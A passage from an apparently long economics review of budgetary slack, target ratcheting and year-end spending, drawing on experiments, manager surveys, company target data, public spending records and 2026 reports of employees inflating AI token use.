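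Salespeople in their first year behaved as if they didn't expect ratcheting, and those with longer service took more account of it. This kind of learning did not appear in the warehouse trials. The salespeople had more of their pay at stake, and a single supervisor set their goals every month, so they had many chances to connect a good month with a harder goal.

### When people find the incentive

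People can have an incentive to hold back for months without acting on it. How directly past results affect later pay seems to explain much of the difference between experiments. Chaudhuri's agents seldom hid their costs, and Abeler and colleagues point out that those agents faced a scheme like the complex one Abeler's team tested, in which current effort changed the reward for later effort. Ratchet effects appeared in the experiments by Cooper and colleagues and by Charness and colleagues, where a worker or firm that revealed high ability simply lost later earnings, as in the simple scheme Abeler's team tested.

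A clear warning also makes the ratchet effect more likely to appear. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) had participants do real work in a laboratory for pay per unit that fell when output passed a visible threshold, and found that they held back. Abeler and colleagues describe a study by Bruce Shearer of 27 tree planters, who slowed down when they knew, without having to infer it from a formula, that working too fast could lower their pay per tree.

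People can also learn about a ratchet from each other. In Cardella and Depew's experiment, the ratchet effect reappeared when workers could communicate. Communication could have helped them understand the scheme or agree to work more slowly. The machine-shop workers in older accounts did both, and their employers made the ratchet easier to recognize by cutting rates without warning and never raising them.

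All these experiments concern effort, output or sales. None gave participants a spending budget that shrank when they left money unspent, so they don't directly measure how often people would waste money to protect a budget. A rule that sets next year's budget at this year's spending would be easier to understand than the warehouse's rule, because it is already in money and needs no calculation of standard hours. Budget holders also meet the rule every year and can ask colleagues about it, so they would probably notice the incentive more readily than the warehouse workers did, although spending leftover money takes more effort than slowing down.

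## Surveys, interviews and press reports

Researchers have been asking managers about slack since the 1960s. Managers with real budgets have more at stake than students in a laboratory. They readily say that padding happens, but fewer admit to it in their own units. Researchers still disagree about which questions would detect padding.

### What managers admit

Many later surveys borrowed their questions from Mohamed Onsi's *Factor Analysis of Behavioral Variables Affecting Budgetary Slack* (1973). Onsi carried out interviews at five large companies, then sent a questionnaire to 132 managers at seven companies, of whom 107 replied. Ito (2015), in *Approaches and Questions to Measurements of Budgetary Slack*, lists the four statements that Onsi used to measure slack. Managers rated each one from "always" to "never":

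- To protect themselves, managers submit a budget they can safely meet.
- To be safe, a plant manager agrees one standard with subordinates and another with top management.
- In good times, a plant manager accepts a reasonable amount of slack in a department's budget.
- Slack helps managers do things that nobody has officially approved.

About 80% of the managers in Onsi's study said that they bargained for slack. None of the other evidence here comes from asking managers directly about their own budgets.

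Prendergast (1999), in *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, asked unit managers about slack in their colleagues' budgets and in their own. The questionnaire went to all 91 unit managers at four companies in western Ireland, and 74 gave valid replies. Statements implying that colleagues padded their budgets met with 84% agreement. Asked about their own cost centres, only 19 of the 74 managers (26%) gave answers that on balance implied slack.

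Managers may be less honest about themselves than about colleagues, as Prendergast suspects, or they may overestimate how much their colleagues pad. The questions also differed, and those about a manager's own unit mainly asked how easy the budget was to meet. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many managers pad.

Prendergast then held 25 interviews and concluded from them that the questionnaire had seriously understated slack at one of the companies, a state-owned utility. One manager there insisted "I don't put in slack!" but conceded, when pressed, that the unit dropped projects late in the year if they would take it over budget. Another explained that managers received money for every job in their plan and dropped something less urgent when new work came up. Much of the slack lay in work that managers had promised but could postpone, and they may not have thought of this as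 padding.

At an American-owned company, top management insisted that every plant stay within its cost budget whatever happened. Managers there called some slack "essential", but they could not spend it freely in case they needed it later. The lowest slack scores came from an Irish company whose managers said the finance department understood their costs too well for padding to work.

### Why the findings conflict

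Participative budgeting lets managers pad their budgets, but it can also help their superiors learn what the unit needs. Surveys have found signs of both effects. The managers Onsi surveyed reported less slack when they took more part in setting budgets, but Collins (1978) couldn't reproduce the result. Govindarajan (1986) found that participation was associated with less slack only where the work was highly uncertain. Across Prendergast's four companies, the correlation between participation and slack was very close to zero, although at the utility slack was higher when managers had more opportunity to voice their opinions.

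Prendergast's interviews suggest that one reason may be that participation reduces slack when superiors understand what they hear and increases it when they don't. At a loss-making American company, managers thought their superiors used budget meetings to find places to cut. The utility's finance staff said they lacked the technical knowledge to notice slack. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a few companies, and Prendergast arrived at it after the statistical tests had failed.

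Studies of strict budgets also conflict. In *Budgeting and the Propensity to Create Budgetary Slack* (1985), Kenneth Merchant found that managers seemed more inclined to create slack if a tight budget forced them to make frequent adjustments to avoid overspending. Van der Stede (2000), in *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*, surveyed 341 heads of business units at large diversified companies based in Belgium. In the 153 usable replies, stricter control was associated with less slack. The findings could both be right, because Merchant studied managers' inclination to create slack, while Van der Stede mostly asked how easy the resulting budget was. Strict superiors may give managers more reason to pad their budgets and also catch more of the padding.

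The effect of private information has been just as hard to establish. Dunk (1993) analysed 72 replies from manufacturers in Sydney with more than 100 employees. Dunk expected the most slack where managers helped to set their budgets, knew more than their superiors, and were judged by the budget. Contrary to the economic models, that combination went with less slack. Concern for honesty or reputation, which limited padding in the laboratory, might explain this. But managers who are judged by the budget may also find any budget demanding, even one they have padded, in which case their answers would understate the slack.

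### Easy budgets and padded budgets

Dunk asked managers how far they agreed that their budget was easy to attain, that it was not especially demanding, that it gave them no particular reason to worry about efficiency, and that its targets were difficult to reach. Agreement with the last statement counted as less slack. Van der Stede used similar questions but also asked whether managers had succeeded in submitting a budget that was easy to attain, which is closer to asking about padding.

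Questions about how easy a budget is may not measure padding, since a manager can pad a request and still get a tight budget, or make an honest request and get an easy one. Similarly, Ito points out that the gap between budget and actual cost in accounting records combines padding with forecasting errors and real changes in efficiency.

Merchant and Manzoni, in *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers* (1989), interviewed the managers of 54 profit centres, units responsible for both revenue and costs, at 12 North American corporations. Each manager estimated how likely the unit had seemed to at least meet its annual budget when superiors approved it. By these estimates, most targets were achievable eight or nine years out of ten.

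Some researchers treat a greater than 50% chance of meeting a target as evidence of slack. Ito objects that managers with a record of success may be optimistic, and that many of these managers said they had to work hard to meet their targets. A truthful report can also produce a target with better than even odds. Under Weitzman's formula with rates of 1, 2 and 4, a manager who hides nothing chooses a target that the enterprise will meet two times in three.

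Slack can't be measured from the probability of meeting a target alone, even if that probability is accurate. Suppose two divisions each have normally distributed profits with a mean of 100. If the standard deviation is 5, a target of about 95 gives an 85% chance of success. If it is 20, the target must be about 79 to give the same chance. Both managers would report 85%, although the second has four times as much slack.

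A few researchers have compared managers' answers with company accounts. Leavins (1987) surveyed 168 department heads at public companies in Houston about slack and also estimated it from changes in overheads and profits. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Participation was strongly related to the slack managers reported, but not at all to the slack estimated from the accounts. Ito points out that the accounts would miss any slack a department never spent, so the poor match doesn't prove the managers' answers were wrong.

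A Thai study by Damrongsukniwat and colleagues (2011) raises doubts about which questions to keep. Its measure, based on company accounts and budgets, had a correlation of 0.58 with answers to two of Dunk's original questions, which Dunk had dropped because they fitted poorly with the rest. It had no significant relationship with the kind of question that Dunk had kept. Only 38 of the 387 companies surveyed replied, so this is weak evidence for bringing the old questions back, but a set of questions can produce consistent answers without measuring padding.

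### Slack that companies allow

Cyert and March, who introduced the idea of organisational slack, thought it could be useful as well as wasteful. In their account, slack builds up in good times without anyone planning it, and in bad times the organisation can draw on it before cutting anything essential. Managers sometimes describe their own slack in this way. *The Situational and Control Determinants of Business Units' Slack* (2015) summarises a study by Elmassri and Harris in which managers at an Egyptian petroleum company regarded slack as a way to manage risk and did not think they were cheating their superiors.

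Companies don't use up all their slack in bad years, however. Ito notes that Onsi's interviews and Schiff and Lewin's early company studies found managers building slack into budgets during downturns, when a simple buffer should be shrinking. Those managers may have been protecting themselves rather than the company, or expecting conditions to get worse.

In Merchant and Manzoni's study, the managers' superiors knew that the targets were easy and had reasons to accept them, although most accounting textbooks of the time said that a target motivates people best if they have less than an even chance of meeting it. Head office uses budgets to plan as well as to motivate, and a division that budgets for sales it has only an even chance of making may hire staff and buy stock it doesn't need. Easier targets made company profits more predictable, reduced the temptation to manipulate results near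 the end of the year, and let head office leave capable managers alone.

The managers had their own motives, including larger expected bonuses, more freedom and more chances to be seen as winners. Their superiors approved of the slack, unlike the owner in Antle and Eppen's model, who would remove it if the true cost were visible. This approval doesn't prove that the amount of slack was right, since the superiors might have known that a target was easy without knowing how easy.

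Davila and Wouters (2005) studied one company's four distribution centres and found that the company deliberately allowed the centres more slack when they were busier. The slack let managers maintain customer service as well as control costs.

Yang and colleagues (2009) asked research managers at Taiwanese high-tech companies how badly their output would suffer if the department lost 10% of its budget or staff time. Among the 102 who gave usable replies, innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack. The question is a good measure of spare resources, but the answers don't show whether the slack came from padding or good luck.

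Van der Stede found that managers with less slack concentrated more on short-term results. If tight budgets cause this focus, a company that cuts slack may lose some of the savings because its managers neglect training or research. The relationship is weak, though. According to Taylor's (2004) summary of the paper, the model explained only 6.7% of the variation in managers' time horizons, and managers rated both their own slack and their own time horizons. In a later post for LSE Business Review, Van der Stede warned that pressure to remove slack can eventually lead managers to falsify the accounts.

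Some companies may also allow slack because looking for it takes too much work. Van der Stede (2001), in *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy*, found that diversified companies had more slack but did not rely more on controls to reduce it. Top managers there may accept slack so that they have less information to process.

### Why companies keep budgets, and where they start

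Libby and Lindsay (2007) surveyed finance managers for *Beyond Budgeting or Better Budgeting?* The managers recognised gaming as a built-in weakness of budgeting, but on the whole they found budgeting more helpful than harmful and wanted to improve it rather than abolish it.

Shastri and Stout (2008), in *Budgeting*, followed this up with a survey of 720 accounting and finance staff at for-profit companies, mostly in the United States. About 84% of those who answered the question considered budgets useful for controlling operations. In 78% of companies, managers' pay depended partly on meeting budget goals, and one complaint was that this encouraged people to build "fluff" into their budgets. A company can therefore value its budgets for controlling spending while knowing that some of the figures are false. Fewer than 3% of recipients replied to the questionnaire, and Shastri and Stout acknowledge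 that accountants may favour a process they run.

Budgets also often start from earlier ones. Tan and Low (2017), in *Budgeting Practice in Singapore*, surveyed 356 accountants in 2015. About 41% worked for firms that negotiated changes to last year's budget without a business plan, and another 23% worked for firms that adjusted it with one. The accountants were familiar with ratcheting and with sandbagging (deliberately aiming low).

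Whether a firm's ratcheting rewards waste depends on whether the firm also looks at what the unit spent last year. Many firms probably do, but the survey didn't include a question about this, so these percentages don't measure how many firms ratchet in a way that rewards waste.

Repeated requests can have causes other than padding. Barasa, Molyneux and colleagues (2017), in *Hospitals as complex adaptive systems*, studied two public hospitals on the Kenyan coast over seven months in 2012 and 2013, and interviewed 72 people. A senior manager said the hospital gave departments "what we gave them last time, or add a bit more". Department managers often resubmitted their previous requests, which made it easier for the hospital to repeat its allocations.

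Barasa and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of money and to low morale. One senior manager put the gap between departments' requests and the hospital's own revenue at almost 50%. The hospital struggled to pay for drugs and casual workers, and managers had stopped revising their requests because they didn't expect a new one to make any difference. Someone who saw only the large, unchanging requests might mistake them for padding.

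Both hospitals also gave more money to departments that collected more in patient fees. Those departments could then treat more paying patients and attract still more money. This rule gave departments no reason to collect less than they could, but it moved money away from patients who couldn't pay. Government policy made care free for children under five, so the hospitals gave children's departments a lower priority. One manager with a small budget bought only medicines that the hospital could sell.

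### AI token budgets in 2026

In early 2026, several technology companies began measuring how many tokens their employees used on AI tools. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered more than 85,000 staff and displayed the 250 heaviest users. Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some employees had left AI agents working for hours to raise their scores.

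Engineers described the waste to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software developers. Engineers at Meta said that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing work to throw away. An engineer at Microsoft, which had its own leaderboard, worried about appearing to use too little AI. This engineer asked AI tools questions that the documentation already answered and had them build prototypes of features that nobody intended to develop.

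Amazon employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. The company had told them that usage would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway, according to *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026).

Meta's leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee who built it had chosen to take it down. By mid-June Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber, AT&T and Walmart were now limiting employees' use of AI.

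These employees were inflating a performance measure rather than defending a budget. They used extra tokens to look productive or to avoid attention, and none of them is reported to have feared a smaller allowance next month. They still overconsumed, since the company paid for work that nobody wanted. An engineer can also waste tokens with very little effort, just by typing a question. If a company did base allowances on past use, this ease would make it more tempting to waste tokens to protect an allowance.

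Salesforce came closer to having a target that could rise with use. Gergely reports that its engineers could see a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. They could also look up what colleagues spent, and many aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even if nobody's work changes. Shopify avoided much of the problem, apparently because its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were doing with the tokens.

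The practice may have been less common than the headlines suggested. Analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 business customers, and Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) concluded in *TokenBudgeting* that reports of token waste were overstated and that the cases at Meta and Uber came from poor incentives they had not found elsewhere. They met some of these customers at an AI industry conference, and an employee who wastes tokens might not admit it. But at many of the companies, most employees stayed well below their limits, so few would have had a reason to protect an allowance.

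Most of the companies had a cap, ranging from $250 a month to tens of thousands of dollars. One cybersecurity company set a guideline of $800 for junior staff and between $1,600 and $4,000 for senior staff. An American airline included tokens in each project's budget, which depended on the project's expected revenue. None of the press reports describes a company that based a team's allowance on the team's past use.

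To save tokens under the caps, some employees drafted ideas in a free chatbot that didn't count towards the limit, then moved to the metered tools. At an aerospace manufacturer with a $250 monthly cap, some heavy users spent their whole allowance in four days, and the company later let employees ask for more. Uber also considers requests above its $1,500 limit case by case. If managers base approval mainly on past use, employees could gain by using tokens they don't need, but Huang and colleagues don't report how managers decide.

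## Company data on performance targets

Company records let researchers test separately whether firms raise targets after good results and whether managers hold back because of it. In the warehouse trials, the company ratcheted its targets and the workers hardly responded, so evidence that a firm ratchets doesn't prove that it loses any effort as a result.

### How firms revise targets

*Empirical tests of budget ratcheting and its effect on managers' discretionary accrual choices* (Leone and Rock, 2002) studied a single company that raised targets after managers beat them but lowered them less, if at all, after managers fell short. One argument for this asymmetry is that it encourages managers to make lasting improvements, because a one-off gain leaves them with a higher target that they can't meet once the gain is gone.

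*Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2013) found a similar asymmetry in 376 branches of a large European travel company between 2002 and 2006. Regional directors negotiated each branch's sales target with its manager, without a formula. The next target rose by 0.96% for each 1% by which a branch beat its target, but fell by only 0.33% for each 1% by which it fell short.

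At those rates, a lucky year can hurt a manager for several years. Suppose a branch with a target of 100 sells 110 by luck and then goes back to selling 100. Ignoring general growth, its target is 109.6 in the second year, 106.4 in the third and 104.3 in the fourth. If the company lowered targets as readily as it raised them, the third-year target would be about 100.4.

Single companies may be unusual, but *Earnings targets and annual bonus incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2014) reports a mid-2009 survey of executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 666 companies and business units. The table gives medians from the 2012 working-paper version. The first two columns of figures are percentages of sales, and "more profitable" firms are those whose 2008 profit as a share of sales was above the sample median.

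| Firm in 2008 | Profit against 2008 target | Change in target for 2009 | Estimated chance of meeting 2009 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| More profitable, met target | +1.33 | 0.00 | 70% |
| More profitable, missed target | −2.78 | −2.08 | 50% |
| Less profitable, met target | +0.26 | +0.05 | 62.5% |
| Less profitable, missed target | −2.72 | −0.42 | 40% |

The more profitable firms typically left their targets unchanged after a good year and cut them substantially after a bad one, the opposite of what Leone and Rock had found. The less profitable firms missed their targets by about as much but cut them far less. Indjejikian and colleagues conclude that firms make only limited use of past results when setting targets, which lets successful managers keep some of the benefit of doing well.

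Executives who had missed their 2008 target rated their chance of meeting the next one 22 percentage points lower than those who had met it, after allowing for the type of firm. Those at less profitable firms rated their chance a further 11 points lower, but this second gap largely disappeared once the analysis also allowed for industry, expected growth and other differences.

The executives gave these estimates several months into 2009. If a firm did well in 2008 and was still doing well that spring, its target would have looked easy by then, even if it had been demanding when set. The survey also covers only one revision of targets, made during a severe recession, after 54% of the firms had missed the previous year's target.

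Some weaker firms may have kept targets high because they disliked budgeting for a loss. Thirty-eight firms set their 2009 profit target at exactly zero, while only nine targeted a loss of up to 1% of sales. On average, executives with a target of zero gave themselves a 31% chance of meeting it, compared with 52% for those with a positive target.

Van der Stede, who worked on the study, doubts that easy targets last. In LSE's *Target Ratcheting*, he points out that successful managers' targets are easy only compared with other people's, and that a change in the business can quickly leave a successful manager struggling.

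### Slowing down after a good start

A manager who fears a higher target can sell less or report less profit. Leone and Rock found signs that managers did the latter, using accounting estimates to offset temporary gains in profit. For example, a division with a windfall of 20 could raise its allowance for unpaid bills by 20 and report an ordinary year. The company loses no sales this way, but its accounts become less accurate. A researcher who saw only the reported profit might think the manager had worked less.

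In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, Bouwens and Kroos (2011) studied sales by retail store managers. Managers with good sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Because the company based the next year's target on current sales, managers who cut back were more likely to beat that target than those who didn't.

Luck alone can produce both patterns. Suppose every store normally sells 100 a quarter and no manager ever holds back. One store has three lucky quarters of 110 and then an ordinary one of 100, as if its manager had slowed down. If next year's target equals this year's sales, the store's target is 430, although it can expect to sell only 400. A second store has the same three lucky quarters and then an unlucky one of 80. Its target is 410, so it is more likely than the first store to meet its target.

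To show that a manager held back, a researcher has to show that fourth-quarter results were worse than they would have been if earlier good luck had run out. A bonus ceiling can also explain a weak fourth quarter, because a manager who is close to the ceiling by September gains little from further sales that year, regardless of how those sales affect the next target.

Unusual weather makes a month's target easier or harder by chance, so it can help separate luck from effort. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, a study of retail staff presented in 2025, uses weather this way and finds that difficult but achievable targets increased daily sales. A firm that raises a target after a good year may therefore gain some effort next year in return for what it loses this year, and a comparison covering only this year would miss that gain.

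### When a higher target is easier to meet

Researchers have often inferred the ratchet effect from the way firms revise targets. They reasoned that if targets rise after success but don't fall after failure, managers must have a reason to hold back. Matějka and colleagues use a model to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. They propose asking instead whether a good year makes the next target seem harder to the manager.

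Suppose a division that could only just meet a target of 100 makes a lasting improvement and can now produce 110. If the firm adds 60% of the gap to the next target, the target rises to 106, which the division can beat by 4. If the extra 10 had come from luck, or from a burst of effort that nobody could repeat, a target of 106 would be harder to meet than the old one. The target rises by 6 in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the increase alone whether the firm has punished the manager, and needs to know how difficult the target has become.

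Matějka and colleagues applied this test to nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Firms did raise managers' targets after good performance, as earlier studies had found. But after a good year, managers tended to see their next target as less difficult than the last, so the researchers rejected the ratchet effect for senior managers. The fall in difficulty was larger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance and where firms could make more credible long-term commitments, as one would expect if firms deliberately let those managers keep part of what they had gained.

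Temporary good performance can't easily explain this result, since it would make the next target seem harder. Confidence might explain some of it, because a manager who has just succeeded may see any target as easy. Managers who did badly may also have left their jobs and dropped out of the surveys, making the remaining answers less representative.

The test can also miss some loss of effort. Suppose the manager of the improved division earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target. Producing 110 earns 10 this year and 4 next year. Hiding the improvement earns nothing this year and 10 next year, because the target stays at 100. The manager does better by revealing the improvement, and the next target is easier to meet than the last. But each extra unit produced this year still reduces next year's bonus by 0.6, so the manager has less reason to work hard than under a fixed target. The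 surveys are therefore stronger evidence that senior managers gain from success than that ratcheting doesn't reduce their effort.

### The Chilean salesforce

The most recent large estimate suggests the opposite. It comes from the Chilean drinks company where Brahm and Poblete had earlier changed the goals for wine and spirits. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the salesforce set monthly goals as they saw fit. When a salesperson beat a goal by 10%, the average supervisor raised the next month's goal by about 6%, but some raised it by only 1% and others by the full 10%. The company then began setting these salespeople's goals with a published formula that it already used elsewhere.

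Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) followed about 320 salespeople from January 2016 to July 2017 in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*. Salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted targets most harshly gained most from the change, as expected if ratcheting had been holding sales down. The researchers estimated that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by an average of 19%. Moving from no ratcheting to some reduced sales by about twice as much as moving from average to high ratcheting.

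Researchers estimate that ending ratcheting completely would raise sales by 34–39%. They treat this as an upper limit because no firm could credibly promise never to use past results to set targets.

Salespeople responded immediately, and those with more education responded no differently from the rest. Bojilov and colleagues suggest two reasons, besides the salespeople's longer experience, why the warehouse workers behaved differently. The drinks company wrote the new rule into its contracts, so the salespeople could expect it to last. The company is also Chile's largest drinks producer, so it faces little competition for their skills. A 1999 study of farming contracts by Allen and Lueck found no ratcheting, perhaps because competition there was strong.

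The new formula was itself a ratchet. Each month's goal was the sum of 25% of the previous month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. Each extra case sold raised later goals by a total of one case, half of it a year later. Someone who planned a year ahead would have found this almost as discouraging as a harsh supervisor. Since sales rose so much, the salespeople were probably thinking mainly about the next month's goal, as Bojilov and colleagues assume in their model. Delaying a target increase can restore much of the incentive for people who plan only a month ahead, even if the target eventually rises just as far.

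The estimate is reliable only if sales in the different teams would otherwise have followed the same trend. Bojilov and colleagues measured each supervisor's habits from 2015 records, so luck in later sales could not distort that measure. They also found no convincing sign that the company moved people between supervisors because of their sales. But about half of the salespeople changed supervisor in the reorganisation, and some may have sold more simply because they had a new boss. Supervisors who raised goals aggressively may also have managed badly in other ways. Comparisons between supervisors before the reorganisation gave an effect only a third to a half as large, and it was not statistically significant.

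Daily sales under the formula also fit the ratchet effect. Salespeople sold 11.8% less per day when they had reached 90–100% of the month's goal than when they were below 80%, and 27% less when they were above 120%. The commission stopped rising at 125% of the goal, which helps explain the slowdown at the top but not the one just before the goal. Customers may be part of the reason, since a bar that stocks up early in the month needs fewer deliveries at the end.

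In a 2017 document from wage negotiations, union leaders described the goals as a "brake on sales", and one salesperson said "I just meet the goals". These statements are consistent with the sales figures, although a union that wants easier goals has a reason to make them.

The Chilean results and the executive surveys may both be right. The salespeople had monthly goals, which a supervisor or a formula set largely from recent sales. Senior managers usually have annual targets, and their superiors can take the reasons for a good year into account. Frequent revision weakens the incentive in Weitzman's model too. But the ratchet effect can also occur among professional staff with annual targets. Bojilov and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Macartney of schools that could earn a bonus if pupils improved enough on their earlier scores. Pupils' performance fell, as one would expect if teachers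 were keeping the starting point low.

### Comparing managers with their peers

A firm can look at similar units as well as a manager's own record when it sets targets. A manager at the travel company told Aranda and colleagues that "to talk about targets is to talk mainly about justice", and that the firm should expect the same performance from teams with the same work and resources.

Aranda and colleagues compared each branch's sales target per employee with what the other branches in its region had actually sold per employee. For each percentage point by which a branch's target exceeded its peers' sales, its next target rose by about half a point less. Directors also seemed to use this comparison to interpret a branch's own results. When a branch beat its target, they carried more of the gain into the next target if the original target had been easy than if it had been hard, perhaps because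 they thought a branch with an easy target was catching up and would stay there.

The asymmetry between raising and lowering targets disappeared for branches whose targets were close to their peers' sales. For these branches, directors carried a little more than half of a gain or a shortfall into the next target. The uneven revisions that Leone and Rock found may therefore depend partly on how much the firm knows about a unit.

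Some of the peer effect could come from directors correcting their own mistakes. If a director set one branch's target too high last year, the target would exceed the peers' sales and would probably rise less this year, even if the director never looked at the other branches. The regional directors said in interviews that they compared branches, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Aranda and colleagues studied how directors set targets, but did not test whether managers worked harder as a result. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues, 2018) provides a model and evidence that including peers' past performance in targets can reduce the ratchet effect. The peers must be comparable, since a branch in a declining town would otherwise get an impossible target. The method is also weaker if managers can agree to hold back. That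 would be difficult for hundreds of branches in 13 regions, but the factory workers who punished fast colleagues managed it within a single workshop.

### Trust as an unwritten promise

Promises not to ratchet are hard to write into a contract. Bol and Lill (2015), in *Performance Target Revisions in Incentive Contracts*, argue that some firms and managers reach an unwritten agreement instead. The superior doesn't raise the target when a good result came from hard work or passing luck, and the manager doesn't hold back when the superior raises it because the unit's capacity has grown. This works only if the superior knows why the result was good or trusts the manager's explanation.

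Bol and Lill studied the ratchet effect in a cooperative of banks with a shared bonus framework. Each bank's own board set its manager's targets. According to Strategic Finance, boards that had low-trust relationships with their managers carried about 60% of the gap between actual and target profitability into the next target, while boards in high-trust relationships carried about 27%. If a bank made 8% against a target of 7%, its new target would be about 7.6% with low trust and 7.27% with high trust.

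Among managers who had already met the year's target, performance in the next quarter fell to 87% of the previous quarter's level for those in low-trust relationships and rose to 102% for those in high-trust relationships. Fading luck would lower results in both groups, so it doesn't readily explain the difference.

The lower adjustment rate doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. With a discount rate of 10%, Weitzman's formula implies that managers keep 14% of the incentive when λ is 0.6 and 27% when it is 0.27, so they still have a strong reason to hold back. Managers in trusting relationships may expect the board to carry over only gains that reflect a real change in the bank's capacity, and not those that come from their own effort. The λ of 0.27 is an average, so it could hide this difference.

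Trust may also result from good performance. A board that has watched a manager keep working after meeting the target has good reason to trust that manager and leave the next target alone. If trust arises this way, a new board can't simply choose to have it, because the manager would first have to risk a good year without knowing how the board would respond.

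## Spending records of public bodies

Unnecessary purchases appear in an organisation's accounts, unlike lost sales. Researchers have used public accounts to study how budgets respond to past spending, when in the year offices spend, and occasionally how good the purchases were.

### Budgets after overspending and underspending

*Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances* (Lee and Plummer, 2007) covers 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. Budgets rose more after overspending than they fell after underspending of the same size. Leone and Rock had found the same asymmetry in one company's targets, where it made the targets harder for managers to meet, whereas in a school budget it favours the people who spend the money.

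The asymmetry was strongest in spending outside the classroom, in districts with little competition, and in those where voters had less influence. This fits Lee and Plummer's view that administrators want larger budgets and get them when controls are weak. But costs that carry over into the next year may also explain part of the asymmetry. A district that overspends because it hired staff has the same salaries to pay next year, while one that underspends because it put off a roof repair still has to fix the roof. A sensible school board might therefore treat overspending and underspending differently even if nobody wanted a bigger budget.

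For an office with money left in the final month, only the cut after an underspend matters. The smaller the cut, the less the office gains by wasting money, but under the overspending formula the cut must be very small to remove most of the incentive. The Texas cuts were smaller than the increases, but they may not have been small enough.

Many budget holders expect a cut if they underspend. Army News Service's *End-of-Year 'Use It or Lose It' Budget Mindset to Get Tossed* (2016) quotes Lieutenant General Tom Spoehr on "the perception throughout the Army" that a unit will lose future money if it doesn't spend everything. In *December fever in public finance*, Eichenauer (2016) describes this fear as widespread among officials but says that no evidence supports it.

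American federal agencies seem unlikely to have their budgets cut automatically for underspending. Liebman and Mahoney note that between 2000 and 2009, Congress never finished all its spending bills before the fiscal year began. Until it did, agencies typically kept the funding level Congress had set for the previous year, whether or not they had spent it all. This doesn't protect an Army unit, however, because its superiors can cut its share even if the Army's total stays the same.

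### The last week of September

The American federal fiscal year ends on 30 September. Liebman and Mahoney examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 16.5% of the money in the last month and 8.7% in the last week. Liebman and Mahoney put spending in the last week at 4.9 times the average for the other weeks in both their 2013 working paper and their 2017 article.

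Every major agency's spending surged at the end of the fiscal year, but not in every category. Agencies must spend annual money on genuine needs of the year for which Congress granted it, so they can't use money left over in September to order next year's fuel. Spending on fuel and weapons systems rose very little. Spending on building repairs, furniture and computing rose sharply, probably because an agency can usually find a current need for them and has some choice about when to buy.

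A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that someone called at 9pm every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, to ask whether the office could use some money in the three hours it had left. In their working paper, last-day spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone. This pattern is uncertain, because the estimate with controls in their 2017 online appendix is not statistically significant.

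A surge of spending isn't necessarily wasteful, so Liebman and Mahoney also looked at the ratings of 686 large computing projects with planned spending of $130 billion. The overall rating combined measures of cost and delay with a judgement by the agency's chief information officer. In the published version of their paper, projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year had at least 2.3 times the odds of a lower score, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017). About 26% of them received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% of other projects. In the working paper, the odds were between 2.2 and 5.6 times as high.

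Large projects account for much of the gap in ratings between last-week projects and those from the rest of the year. In Liebman and Mahoney's working paper, 48.7% of the money in last-week projects went to projects in the bottom two of five rating groups, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. When every project was counted equally, the shares were 10.6% and 5.7%. Last-week projects still did worse, but a few large, poorly rated projects make the problem look more common in the spending shares than it was.

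The lower ratings also reflect the officers' judgement. In the 2017 appendix, year-end projects did not score significantly worse on cost or delay. Managers can reset a milestone after missing it, so those two measures may not reflect problems that the officer knows about. Officers may instead mark a project down because they remember the September rush. Liebman and Mahoney checked this second explanation by comparing officers who had been at the agency for more than three years with newer ones, who were less likely to remember. Both groups gave year-end projects lower ratings, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some effect of memory.

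Haste probably contributed to the low ratings. The share of all federal contracts that were opened to competition but attracted only one bid was 1.3 percentage points higher in the last week of the fiscal year (1.7 in the working paper), from a base of about 20%. Agencies may also leave their least important projects until last and start them only if money remains. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and a low rating means that a project is at risk of failing, not that the agency didn't need it.

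Officials' opinions are more direct evidence of waste. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) cites a 2007 survey by McPherson of Defense Department staff responsible for spending. Of these, 95% said year-end spending was inefficient, and on average they thought 32% of it went to low-priority items or was at least partly wasted.

### Hospitals that stocked up

An office can also use leftover money to buy what it will need next year. In *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets*, Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West (2007) studied 31 US Army hospitals over five years and concluded that their managers stockpiled drugs and other supplies as the year ended.

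Newswise's *Study of army hospitals shows increased but not unwise end-of-year spending* reports that spending averaged $7.7 million in September, $5.3 million in October and $5.6 million in November, then between $6.1 million and $6.9 million a month until the next September. If a normal month is about $6.5 million, September was $1.2 million above normal, and October and November together were $2.1 million below.

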